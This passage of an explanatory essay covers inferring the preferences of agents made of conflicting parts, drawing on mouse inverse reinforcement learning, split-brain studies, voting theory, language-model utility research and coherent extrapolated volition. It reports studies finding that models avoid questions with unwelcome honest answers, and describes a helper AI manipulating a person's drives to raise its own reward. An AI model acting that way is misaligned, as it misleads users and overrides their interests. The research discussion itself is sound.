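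If A and B take turns choosing, A's choice of X over Y rules out ranking Y above X, and B's choice of Y over X rules out the reverse. The same happens with the other two pairs, so the rule leaves X, Y and Z unranked. This avoids the false conclusion that the agent is indifferent, but it gives an assistant no guidance.

We can infer more when the parts agree. If we add the deadlock N, worth 0 to both parts, the agent never takes N when it could have Y, so Y ranks above N. X doesn't rank above N, because B values X and N at 0 and might take either. When the parts take turns, the rule keeps the rankings that would not be contradicted by any part that ever gains control, much as a committee with vetoes does.

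However, the rule ignores how often the agent makes each choice. If A were in control 99 per cent of the time, B's rare choices would still remove every ranking of X, Y and Z. A few slips by an agent with no parts could do the same. The rule can also hide a conflict. If the parts always compromised on Y, the rule would rank Y above X and Z, and the result would not show that each part wanted something else.

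### What an observer learns by assuming that parts take turns

An observer who assumes the right structure can infer much more from the same choices. Suppose that a single part with a fixed ranking controls each choice, and that the menu doesn't affect which part that is. The agent never takes Y from the full menu, so no part ranks Y first, which leaves four of the six possible rankings of X, Y and Z. Of these, only Z–Y–X places Y above X. The agent takes Y over X half the time, so a part with this ranking must be in control half the time. Similarly, only X–Y–Z places Y above Z, and a part with this ranking is in control the other half of the time.

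The observer has now recovered both parts' rankings and their shares of control from data that would look like indifference under the single-utility model. The observer would need to see choices between gambles to learn how strongly each part feels about Y. The data also don't rule out the faulty agent, which violates the assumption that whoever is in control takes the best option.

With four or more options, even this assumption may not be enough. Suppose a diner ranks soup first, then salad, cake and fruit half the time, and salad first, then soup, fruit and cake the other half. Swapping cake and fruit in both rankings would not change how often the diner chooses each option from any menu. The diner would still pick soup or salad whenever either is available, and would pick cake and fruit equally often when they are the only options. So we can't tell from the frequencies whether the part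 that prefers soup to salad also prefers cake to fruit.

The order of the choices could show which preferences belong to the same part, if each part stayed in control for a while. An observer who saw that cake usually followed soup on the same evening could infer that one part wants both. Several recent inverse reinforcement learning methods use this persistence.

### Goals of mice in a maze

Neuroscientists have tried these methods on mice, whose goals change as they become thirsty, tired or curious. In an experiment that Matthew Rosenberg and colleagues published in 2021, two groups of ten mice moved freely in the dark for seven hours through a maze with 127 junctions and end points. One group had restricted access to water and could drink from a port at one end point. The other group had unrestricted access to water and no port in the maze.

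Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (2022), modelled each mouse's reward as a weighted sum of a few "goal maps". A goal map gives a reward to every place in the maze, and its weight changes from second to second. Their program improves the maps and the weights in turn until together they explain the paths well. They selected 200 similar paths from the thirsty mice and 207 from the others, fitted the model to 80 per cent of them and tested it on the rest.

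Two reward maps were enough for each group of mice. For the thirsty mice, one map had a high reward at the water port and the other had a high reward at the entrance, which led to their home. Adding a third map just repeated the water map. The water map had the larger effect at first, but after about six seconds home became more rewarding than water. The other mice had a home map and a map that rewarded many places in the maze but not home. Ashwood and colleagues interpret this second map as a goal of exploring. Their model predicted the unseen paths much better than models with one fixed reward function.

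Nobody could estimate a separate reward for every place at every second without further assumptions, so the model uses only a few maps and assumes that each weight changes slowly. It also assumes that the agent is noisily rational and that the weights follow the same course in all the selected paths. Even then, doubling the values in a map and halving its weight leaves the total reward unchanged, so the weights depend on a choice of scale, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

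Later methods assume that one goal controls the mouse at a time, as when A and B take turns. Hao Zhu and colleagues introduced one in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023; journal version 2024). Ke, Wu and colleagues followed with *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (2025), and Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker with *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026). The methods differ mainly in what a change of goal can depend on.

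| Method | Goals in control | What a change can depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Ashwood and colleagues | Several at once, by weight | Time since the path began |
| Zhu and colleagues | One at a time | The current goal |
| Ke and colleagues | One at a time | The current goal and the mouse's situation |
| Sheng and colleagues | One at a time | Everything the mouse has done on that path |

Zhu and colleagues used the same numbers of paths as Ashwood and colleagues, and found goals that they labelled "thirsty" and "tired" in the water-restricted mice, and "exploring" and "tired" in the others. Ke and colleagues then let the mouse's recent history affect its rewards, because a mouse that has just drunk has less reason to return to the port. Their method treats each sequence of places as a separate situation. With 127 places, a memory of two places gives 127 × 127 = 16,129 situations, so longer memories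 quickly become impractical.

Sheng and colleagues replaced these sequences with a small neural network that reads the path step by step, estimating each time how likely each goal is to be in control. The program multiplies this estimate by the probability that a mouse with that goal would make the observed move, then rescales the results to sum to one. If the network gives water and home a 50 per cent chance each, and the mouse makes a move that is three times as probable for a mouse seeking water as for one heading home, the estimate for water rises to 75 per cent. A penalty for rapid changes favours goals that last for several moves.

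They tested the method on 238 paths of 500 steps each from the thirsty mice and found three goals, which they interpret as seeking water, going home and exploring. The method scored −0.65 on unseen paths, against −0.73 for the method of Ke and colleagues. The scores are logarithms of the probabilities the models assigned to the mice's moves, so closer to zero is better. If they are averages per move, as their size suggests, the newer method assigned the actual move a typical probability of about 52 per cent, and the older one about 48 per cent.

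Nobody knows a mouse's true reward function, so Sheng and colleagues also built a simulated test with known answers. An agent on a grid of 25 squares heads for a goal but becomes more likely to give up each time it meets a barrier. Of the methods compared, theirs predicted the agent's moves best, and it detected when the agent gave up. Its advantage was less clear in recovering what the agent wanted. Its error was 5.60 for the aim of giving up, compared with 6.74 for a method that assumed a single reward function. For the original goal, its error was higher than that method's, at 2.40 compared with 2.06.

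Inferred rewards can also be checked against brain recordings. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares rewards inferred from the movements of freely exploring mice with levels of dopamine, a chemical involved in signalling reward, in a part of their brains. The correlation was around 0.3, which suggests that the inferred rewards are related to dopamine but account for only about 9 per cent of its variation.

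### Counting goals and counting parts

All of these methods need someone to choose the number of goals. Sheng and colleagues tried one to six goals on data from the mice and on recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control, and scored each choice on unseen data.

| Number of goals | Mice | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.87 | −2.52 |
| 2 | −0.76 | −1.81 |
| 3 | −0.65 | −1.43 |
| 4 | −0.59 | −1.17 |
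| 5 | −0.55 | −0.97 |
| 6 | −0.52 | −0.82 |

Every additional goal improved the predictions, so Sheng and colleagues couldn't choose the number of goals from the data alone. Their choices were reasonable. They used three for the mice because the gains were smaller after the third, because the task had two obvious goals apart from exploring, and because Ke and colleagues had used three. They used four for the robot arm because with more goals the recordings broke into segments too short to interpret.

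The robot arm example also shows that a goal found this way may not be a terminal value. The four goals found were approaching or leaving an object, gripping it, carrying it and making small adjustments. A person who wants to move a cup does all these things in order to move it. The method divides behaviour into stretches that different reward functions explain well, and the reward function that fits best can change because the agent has moved on to the next step of a plan.

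The mice are a harder case. Thirst and tiredness might belong to separate parts that compete for control, or a mouse might have a single set of preferences in which water matters less after a drink. In either case, the goal of seeking water would give way to the goal of going home. To tell which is true, an experimenter would need a test like the earlier ones, such as silencing whatever seems to drive the search for water and observing whether another drive takes over.

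### Learning weights when the values have labels

Some researchers name the goals in advance instead of inferring them. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a list of values that matter in a situation. Their program learns a separate reward function for each value, then how much weight an agent gives each one. They tested it in two simulations, one about firefighters and one about drivers choosing routes through a road network modelled on Shanghai's.

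In the second simulation, the values were correlated, which made the weights harder to learn. If the fastest route is usually also the cheapest, a driver who takes it could care about either time or money. Conflict between the parts helps an observer infer their weights. A and B rank X, Y and Z in opposite orders, so their weights affect which option wins. If they ranked the options the same way, the same option would win at any weights.

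*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that learns from comparisons between whole courses of action. Each person says which of two courses they prefer overall and which one serves each named value better. In our example, we would ask which of X and Y is better by A's standard, which by B's standard, and which the agent prefers. The method assumes that people largely agree about what each value means, and that each person's overall preference is a weighted sum with positive weights that add up to one.

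These assumptions can narrow the weights considerably. If the observer knows A's and B's numbers and sees the agent prefer Y to both X and Z, A's weight must lie in the range we calculated earlier, roughly 45 to 56 per cent on the original scales.

The method can also sort a society into groups of people with similar weights. It favours groups whose shared weights predict their members' preferences well, and penalises groups that are too similar to each other. This gives a way to choose the number of groups. But the method requires knowing who gave each answer, and an observer of a divided agent doesn't know which part made each choice.

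Labels don't help if the agent combines its values in a way the model doesn't allow. Suppose A and B take turns choosing, and an observer who knows how each scores the options assumes fixed weights and the usual formula for noisy choice. The agent still picks each option in any pair half the time, so the best-fitting weight for A is very close to one half. With equal weights, Y scores 5.5 and the other two score 5 each, so the model ranks Y first and predicts that the agent will take it about 45 per cent of the time when all three options are available, but the agent never takes Y in that case.

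## Asking the agent what it wants

When a divided agent says what it wants, the answer comes from whatever controls the reply, which may be only one of its parts. Still, if an agent can talk, asking seems easier than working out what it wants from its choices.

Some evidence for this comes from patients whose surgeons treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres joining the two halves of the brain. In most people the left hemisphere controls speech. In *A Divided Mind* (1977), Joseph LeDoux, Donald Wilson and Michael Gazzaniga described a teenage patient, P.S., whose right hemisphere couldn't speak but could spell. They read him a question with the key word missing, then flashed that word to the left of where he was looking, so that only his right hemisphere saw it. He answered by arranging letter tiles with his left hand, which the right hemisphere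 controls. When they asked what job he wanted, he spelled "automobile race", but when he answered aloud, he said he wanted to be a draftsman.

Another experiment with P.S. suggests that the speaking part may not know what it is leaving out. The researchers showed his right hemisphere a snow scene and his left hemisphere a chicken's claw. When he chose matching pictures, he pointed to a shovel with his left hand and a chicken with his right. Asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. He had probably chosen the shovel because of the snow, which his left hemisphere hadn't seen, but he explained the choice without hesitating.

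P.S. was unusual, because few split-brain patients can produce words with the right hemisphere. Teenagers with intact brains also name different careers on different days, so the two job answers are weak evidence of two lasting ambitions. Later researchers dispute whether such patients have two minds. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues described two patients who could report, in speech or with either hand, whether a shape had appeared anywhere in their field of vision and where it was. They couldn't compare shapes on opposite sides, however. The team concluded that the surgery had divided the patients' perception but not their consciousness. Gazzaniga and colleagues replied that one hemisphere can pick up cues from the other, for example by noticing a small movement, and so appear to know what the other saw.

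Companies and people raise the same difficulty. A company's press office answers questions for departments it may not have consulted. A dieter will describe her aims differently before and after dinner, and an interviewer who always calls after dinner will hear only one version.

### What people say and what their brains pursue

The alignment researcher Jessica Taylor thinks we should look for a person's values in the brain's optimisers, meaning structures that approximately maximise some utility function, rather than in what the person says. She assumes that the brain contains at least one optimiser and leaves open whether it contains several. She discounts what people say mainly because they often misreport what they want. Many societies have punished anyone who rejected the official values, so people learned to profess them, which is easier than changing what their brains pursue.

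Taylor accepts that an AI could learn to predict what people would say about their values in many situations. She doubts that people would want such a system to control the future, because it would optimise for their approval. She also sees no obvious way to train a system to report its true estimate of human values. Values are mental states, so nobody has a list of correct answers to compare with the estimate, whereas an engineer can check whether a robot has washed the dishes without breaking them.

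Some of Taylor's readers objected that she attributes too much of human value to the brain's inherited machinery. One pointed out that the same species produced both the Jains, who avoid harming any living thing, and the armies of Genghis Khan. Another argued that upbringing changes what people's optimisers pursue, so people in past societies mostly meant what they said, however terrible it was. If that is right, people's statements are better evidence of what they want than Taylor allows.

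Statements that people would stand by on reflection may also deserve weight, even if they describe people's drives poorly. A smoker who is trying to quit has a craving that passes the earlier tests for a part with its own aim, since she will go out in the rain to find an open shop. She would still be angry if an assistant bought her cigarettes because it had found the craving in a brain scan. When she says she wants to quit, she takes a side between her drives, and a list of those drives would leave out this meta-preference.

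Taylor's method would at best find two opposite rankings for the agent made up of parts A and B, without showing how to combine them. Asking the agent produces a single answer, but if A controls the agent's speech, that answer is X and the listener never hears of B.

### Serving the answer of the whole

A helper could accept this limitation and provide whatever the agent as a whole asks for. Kulveit and Hadshar call this alignment at the boundary of the system. They argue that voting and other human ways of combining preferences represent them imperfectly, so the helper will systematically neglect some parts. For example, if A wins every internal vote, the helper will always deliver X.

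The other problem is that a capable helper can learn how the parts produce the answer and then interfere with them. In Kulveit and Hadshar's example, someone asks an AI assistant to make them more productive at work. The person also pays attention to friends, family, sports and art. If the assistant made them stop caring about these, they would probably give work more attention, at least for a while. The assistant may understand that the person doesn't "really want" this and do it anyway, because it serves the request.

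The same incentive appears in our table of values. Suppose A and B have equal weights and the helper's reward is the weighted score of the option it delivers. Its best choice is Y, which scores 5.5. If it first persuades the agent to give A 90 per cent of the weight, it can deliver X and score 9. The agent reports greater satisfaction, but B's outcome has fallen from 5 to 0.

One reader suggested avoiding the problem by building AI systems that do what people say and cause no damage. Kulveit answered that such systems would still serve the output of the whole agent, and that the two instructions conflict. Almost any action carries some risk of damage, so a strict reading would forbid the system to do anything. He also expects strong learners to work out what led a person to give an instruction, whether or not anyone wants them to. Another reader added that people disagree about what counts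 as damage, such as whether leg-lengthening surgery is an injury or an improvement.

### Questioning each part separately

Suppose instead that the helper could question A and B separately. If it adds up the numbers they report, each part has a reason to choose a large scale. For example, B can make Z win by doubling its numbers.

The helper could ask only for rankings. Suppose it adds up Borda points (2 for a first choice and 1 for a second), and X wins any tie. From each row below to the next, one part changes its report to get a result it likes better.

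| A's reported ranking | B's reported ranking | Points for X, Y, Z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| X–Y–Z (true) | Z–Y–X (true) | 2, 2, 2 | X |
| X–Y–Z (true) | Y–Z–X | 2, 3, 1 | Y |
| X–Z–Y | Y–Z–X | 2, 2, 2 | X |
| X–Z–Y | Z–Y–X (true) | 2, 1, 3 | Z |

When A and B are both honest, X wins, which is B's worst result. B can get Y by claiming that Y is its favourite. A can then restore X by claiming that Y is its least favourite. B then does best by telling the truth again, which makes Z win. A's best response is to tell the truth too, so X wins again. A helper that reads the reports at any one moment can't tell which are true.

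No change to the scoring would remove this problem in general. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about rules that take a ranking from each voter and select one winner without using chance. If at least three options can win and voters may have any rankings, then either one voter always gets its favourite of those options, or some voter can sometimes do better by misreporting its ranking.

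The theorem holds only under certain conditions, so a helper might avoid it by breaking one of them. One way is to use chance. The voting method in Ngo's sketch of a coalitional agent picks a part at random and adopts its favourite. Neither A nor B gains by lying under this method, but if both vote honestly, it never produces the compromise Y.

Another way is to rule out some rankings. Suppose the helper already knows that Y is a compromise between X and Z, so no part ranks it last. It can then ask each part for its favourite, add Y to the two answers, and choose the middle one in the order X, Y, Z. A names X, B names Z, and the helper chooses Y. If A named anything else, the result would be Y or Z, so A has no reason to lie, and neither does B. But this works only because the helper knew before asking that no part ranks Y last.

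Ngo argues that the incentive behind dishonesty would remain even if a helper could read the parts' aims directly. In his example, a party to a bargain demands more cake, claiming that it gets very angry without it. This may begin as a bluff. But if the other side can inspect the party's goals, the party may gain by changing itself so that it really does get angry and the inspection confirms its claim.

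A critic replied that the bargain could be based on what each party originally wanted, which a very intelligent AI might reconstruct from records of the other's training. Ngo doubts this, because equally intelligent parties can put as much intelligence into deceiving as into detecting deception. It is also hard to distinguish someone who has sincerely changed from someone who has become better at hiding their goals.

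A part can exaggerate strategically only if it can predict how others will use its answer. A sales department that expects the finance department to cut every budget request by a fifth will ask for more than it needs. The gripping module in Armstrong's robot can't make such predictions, so a programmer can read its Enjoyment variable without worrying that the module has inflated it.

### Forced choices in language models

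Researchers can put the same question to a language model thousands of times in fresh conversations, which they can't do with a person. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues used this in *Utility Engineering* (2025) to test whether models' answers fit a utility function. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and told them to answer only "A" or "B". For most experiments they asked each question ten times, and swapped the order of the options to cancel out any habit of favouring one letter.

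They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with its own average and spread. The more the averages differ relative to the spreads, the more consistently the language model should choose the better outcome. If two outcomes have averages of 1 and 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the language model should choose the first about 84 per cent of the time.

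These utilities predicted the answers of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. Cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, had a probability below 1 per cent in the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues also trained a simple formula to predict utilities from a model's internal activity as it read each outcome. In larger models, this formula predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

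Some of the fitted values were ones that no developer would have chosen. "Utility Engineering" estimates, from curves fitted to many separate comparisons, that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The paper notes that GPT-4o may deny this preference if asked outright.

They also tried to change a model's utilities. They simulated a citizens' assembly by having a larger model answer as six people with profiles drawn from United States census data, then trained the small model Llama-3.1-8B to give the assembly's answers. On test questions, its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. The training and test sets together contained 12,746 questions about only 373 outcomes, so nearly every outcome in the test must also have appeared in training, paired with something else. The test therefore shows that the model learned a ranking it could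 apply to new pairs, but not that it would pursue those outcomes. The model named its highest-utility option in 36.6 per cent of open-ended questions before the training and 30.0 per cent after.

### Changing the wording, the format and the persona

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether superficial changes to the questions affected the utilities. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the request, relabelled the options and placed the questions in the middle of long programming tasks. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed highly correlated across these changes.

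The researchers found that even leading models sometimes chose the same letter whichever way round the options were. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between a car and 3,000 dollars, but it consistently took the money when the sum was 10,000 dollars and the car when it was 1,000. They concluded that models use a fixed letter to express indifference when a prompt doesn't allow them to state it. In support of this, the utilities fit the other answers much better when they counted such cases as an even split.

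In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, two at a time. They also had the models choose between actions in 3,000 detailed dilemmas that set these values against each other. The comparisons produced a stated ranking of the values for each model, and the dilemmas produced a second ranking based on its choices. A correlation of 1 between the two rankings would mean that they were identical, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated.

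In some versions of the abstract comparisons and the dilemmas, Mahajan and colleagues also let the models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". When they offered these answers only in the abstract comparisons, the correlation for Llama-3.1-405B rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When they offered them in both, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because the models gave neutral answers so often that few choices were left to rank.

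In the abstract comparisons, 48 to 100 per cent of answers were neutral, depending on the model, which a forced choice would have hidden. "Equal Preference" resembles indifference, and "Depends" could be a sign of the incomplete preferences we saw in committees with vetoes. But "Depends" could also be a sensible reply from an agent with complete preferences, since nobody can say whether truthfulness matters more than privacy without knowing what is at stake. Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of the rankings, so the correlations describe only the cases in which a model chose one option over the other.

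Changing the persona has a larger effect than changing the wording. When Mazeika and colleagues began the prompt by telling a model that it was a particular politician, they got a different set of utilities for each politician. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13.

Numerical answers can also disagree with each other. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) studied models that estimate how much a person would pay for things. If a model estimates that someone would pay 10 dollars for a mug and 4 for a pen, it should also estimate that they would value the mug as much as the pen plus 6 dollars. The study found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the models' answers. This suggests caution about an assistant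 that questions a model to find out what its user wants. It doesn't show that the models' own preferences are inconsistent, because the judgments were about another person's preferences.

### Stated preferences and actions

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which people show by what they do. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, applied the distinction to language models by comparing the principles a model gives when asked general questions with its decisions in detailed scenarios. For example, they might ask whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, then tell the model it controls the trolley and ask what it would do. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that the trolley is still hypothetical, so both answers are stated preferences. The same objection applies to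 the dilemmas Mahajan and colleagues used.

Wang and colleagues therefore made 20 models do the tasks they chose. In one experiment, a model could choose a job or the same job at twice the length, such as converting 10 temperatures or 20. When tedious and creative tasks had outputs of equal length, models generally chose the shorter version more often for the tedious ones, and the difference was larger in more capable models. In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. All 20 tended to avoid questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Given two otherwise similar questions, a model would avoid the one with the unwelcome answer about 86 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues regard this as a hidden form of sycophancy, since developers train models to be honest and helpful.

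As in *Utility Engineering*, more capable models had fewer cycles in their choices. But several models strongly favoured either the first or the second option because of its position. When Wang and colleagues excluded the models with the strongest bias, the trend weakened for the questions and was no longer statistically significant for a set of professional tasks. They consider the full results more representative, because a model whose choices form cycles is incoherent whatever the cause. *Utility Engineering* treats a similar bias as a way of expressing indifference. The two papers' measures of coherence therefore differ partly because of how they count this bias.

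A model that wants an outcome should also work for it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They fitted utilities by the method of Mazeika and colleagues, which predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for a competition, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. Three other models judged pairs of entries without knowing what the sponsor would fund.

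| Difference between the two prompts | How often the judges preferred the entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high, rather than low | 51.2% |
| Added instruction to make a strong effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, rather than "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, rather than none | 40.5% |

The prospect of an outcome they ranked highly made no reliable difference to how well the models wrote. They evidently weren't already doing their best, since they wrote better when the prompt urged them to. In terms of the earlier tests, the fitted ranking doesn't behave like a terminal value, because a model given a new way to get what it ranks highly doesn't make more use of that way. Consequences can affect the writing, however. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful outcomes that developers had probably trained models to oppose, and the models wrote worse when winning would have funded those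 outcomes.

Other results are mixed. According to Zhou and Ackerman, a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. Wang and colleagues describe another study, *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), in which models agreed almost perfectly with each other about their values but often acted against them.

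### Several parts, noise or no stable preference

Some of the shifts have a pattern, so they won't average out over many questions as ordinary noise would. For example, a model might always answer "A", although it would be strange to infer that part of it wants the letter A. The neutral answers suggest that the model's preferences are weak or missing, at least for abstract values. In that case, a forced choice creates a ranking that the model didn't have before.

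If A and B took control at random for each question, a quarter of all sets of three answers about X, Y and Z would form a cycle. The largest models in *Utility Engineering* had a rate below 1 per cent, so parts with opposed aims can't often have been taking turns in this way within the default persona. But parts that combined their preferences with fixed weights would produce no cycles, because the whole would answer like an agent with a single utility function.

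Personas are the best candidates for parts because each can have a coherent ranking of its own. But a coherent ranking isn't enough, since a novelist can answer a questionnaire as any of her characters without wanting what they want. To count as parts, the personas would also have to influence what the model does when nobody has asked for them. Editing a persona inside the network tests this more directly than asking questions does.

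Questions alone could provide some evidence. A researcher could ask a model to compare X with Y, Y with Z, and X with Z in one conversation, then repeat this in many others. If a single part stayed in control throughout each conversation, the answers would fit the ranking X, Y, Z in some conversations and Z, Y, X in the rest, whereas independent noise would produce all possible combinations, including cycles. But a model can read its earlier answers in the conversation and may just be trying to stay consistent with them.

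## Working out what the agent would want on reflection

What an agent says it wants depends on its present beliefs, mistakes and conflicts. Extrapolation is an attempt to get past these and work out what the agent would want on reflection. It combines three operations that people often treat as one: correcting the agent's beliefs, giving it longer to deliberate, and settling conflicts between its terminal values.

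*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives a simple case of correcting beliefs. Fred asks for one of two boxes because he guesses that it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in the other box. A helper who knows this and gives Fred the box he asked for hasn't really helped him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants the box with the diamond.

In the discussion of *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky outlines how an AI might make such corrections. It would build a model that predicts a person's decisions, separate the terminal values in the model from the beliefs, substitute its own more accurate beliefs and run the model again. Someone about to drink a glass of bleach, thinking it was water, would then choose water. Separating the values from the beliefs is the hard part because, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, an agent's behaviour alone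 isn't enough to distinguish its values from its mistakes.

Thinking for longer can improve a person's plan even when they already have the facts. Yudkowsky imagines someone who wants to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. If they thought for another week, they would see an easier way that takes three ropes and a teddy bear.

Neither operation settles the disagreement between parts A and B. A and B already know what X, Y and Z involve, so correcting their beliefs doesn't change their values. Longer thought might turn up a new option, W, worth 8 to A and 7 to B. Replacing Y with W would be a Pareto improvement. It would also make the parts' weights matter less, because on the original scales a weighted sum selects W when A has about 27 to 78 per cent of the weight, compared with 45 to 56 per cent for Y. But A would still prefer X to W, and B would still prefer Z to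 W.

Long reflection can also change what someone values for its own sake. A person might think about ambition and friendship for years and stop caring about one of them. A helper that foresaw this would have to decide whether her present or later values should count, and more facts wouldn't be enough to decide this. The helper would also need a rule for combining the parts, such as a bargain, or a meta-preference about which part should take priority.

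### Coherent extrapolated volition for one person

Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, as the aim of a very powerful AI. Roughly, it is what people would wish if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. The AI would act on these wishes where they agree. Yudkowsky was writing about humankind, but the idea also applies to one divided person. Knowing more corrects her beliefs, and thinking faster lets her deliberate more. Becoming more the person she wishes she were can settle her conflicts, because it applies her meta-preferences.

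In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he wants to protect others. An AI that can inspect Fred's mind finds that his real motive is hatred. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody, a wish that will grow stronger over the years. The AI predicts that if Fred's hatred faded, he would be horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition doesn't include killing Steve.

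This conclusion depends on which part of Fred the AI weakens. If it had kept the hatred and weakened his scruples, it might have predicted that he would regret hesitating. It should weaken the hatred because Fred wants to lose it and has no such wish about his scruples. With parts A and B, the wishes may not be so one-sided. If each part wanted the other gone, the AI would need another meta-preference to choose between them.

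Yudkowsky uses three provisional terms for the ways an extrapolation can be unreliable. Spread is unpredictability, as when someone has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone wouldn't want the banana if they got it but would complain if they didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the present person. At a short distance, they would readily agree with it. At a medium distance, it would seem obvious only after a long education, and at a long distance they would find it incomprehensible.

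If A and B toss a coin for control, the agent's extrapolated wish shows spread, because nobody can predict whether it will be X or Z. It also shows muddle, because B will object to X and A will object to Z.

When spread and muddle are too great, Yudkowsky wants the AI to stop guessing and either call a programmer or shut down safely. He also thinks it should need stronger grounds to promote something than to prevent a loss. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. He worries, though, that requiring wide agreement could make it too hard to replace the programmers' first version of the procedure with a better one.

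### Fully informed versions of one person

Philosophers have a similar idea, the full-information account of a person's good. On this account, what is good for someone is what she would want for her actual self if she fully understood her options, including what it would be like to live with each one. The imagined, fully informed self is called her ideal adviser. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, lists Henry Sidgwick, John Rawls and Harsanyi among the philosophers and economists who have supported or developed such accounts. Loeb (1995) explains in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* that part of the appeal is that a person's good stays connected to her own motives. Without that connection, it would be unclear why she should take an interest in it.

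An ideal adviser could settle a divided person's conflicts if all the fully informed versions of her gave the same advice. Sobel argued in 1994 that they may not. *Against utilitarianism*, a summary by the writer Gwern, reconstructs his argument, which considers advisers who learn what a life is like by living it. One adviser lives the possible lives one after another and remembers them all. But a career in business would feel different to someone who remembered forty years in a monastery, so her verdict may depend on the order of the lives. Another adviser forgets each life before she starts the next, which removes the effect of order. But she then judges separately from within each life, and her verdicts may conflict.

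Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, discusses choices between very different lives, such as a secular and a religious one, or one in the arts and one in business. Whichever life a person chooses, she will come to value some of what it contains. In a review of the paper, Norlin (1995) contrasts this with choosing between licorice and peach ice cream, which doesn't give the eater new tastes. A tester can clean the taster's palate between flavours and vary the order, as Sobel suggests in his later paper. Nobody can use these methods to compare a life of sympathetic attention to others with a life of resolute obtuseness. Rosati argues that an adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

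Rosati also doubts that the adviser would have any authority. To understand how a tactless person hurts her friends, the adviser must feel empathy for them. But if the tactless person lacks empathy, she may not care what an empathetic adviser wants for her. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are among her motives, so the advice could matter to a tactless person who wished she were kinder. Norlin adds that Rosati hasn't shown that an ideal adviser is impossible, and that her arguments threaten only accounts that require full information. Rosati might accept an account that asked what a person would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing.

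Gwern's main reply is that Sobel's argument requires an adviser who never errs, a standard no method of judging lives could meet. If rough accuracy is enough, the effects of order and memory may be tolerable. But this doesn't help with A and B, because they can disagree without either making an error. A reader of Gwern's summary suggested that when some informed selves recommend one life and others recommend another, we should call the two lives incomparable. The person would then have incomplete preferences, like those of a committee with vetoes.

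Yudkowsky replied to some of these objections in the discussion of *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a wonderful idea, but he doesn't want an AI to give him any for that reason. He therefore thinks the adviser should judge possible lives by the person's current values, including her concern for her future selves, without adopting the desires she would have in each life. This could avoid the effects of order, although he admits he hasn't worked out how to build such an adviser. The adviser would also have to judge by the current values of A and B, which conflict.

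Yudkowsky considers a parliament, proposed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the best model so far for combining the informed selves' volitions into one output when they disagree. Another participant asked why a parliament should be acceptable within one person when people don't accept it as a final answer to conflicts between people. Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, raises the same difficulty for accounts that define moral facts by what a community of ideal advisers would prefer, since someone has to combine the advisers' rankings if they can still differ.

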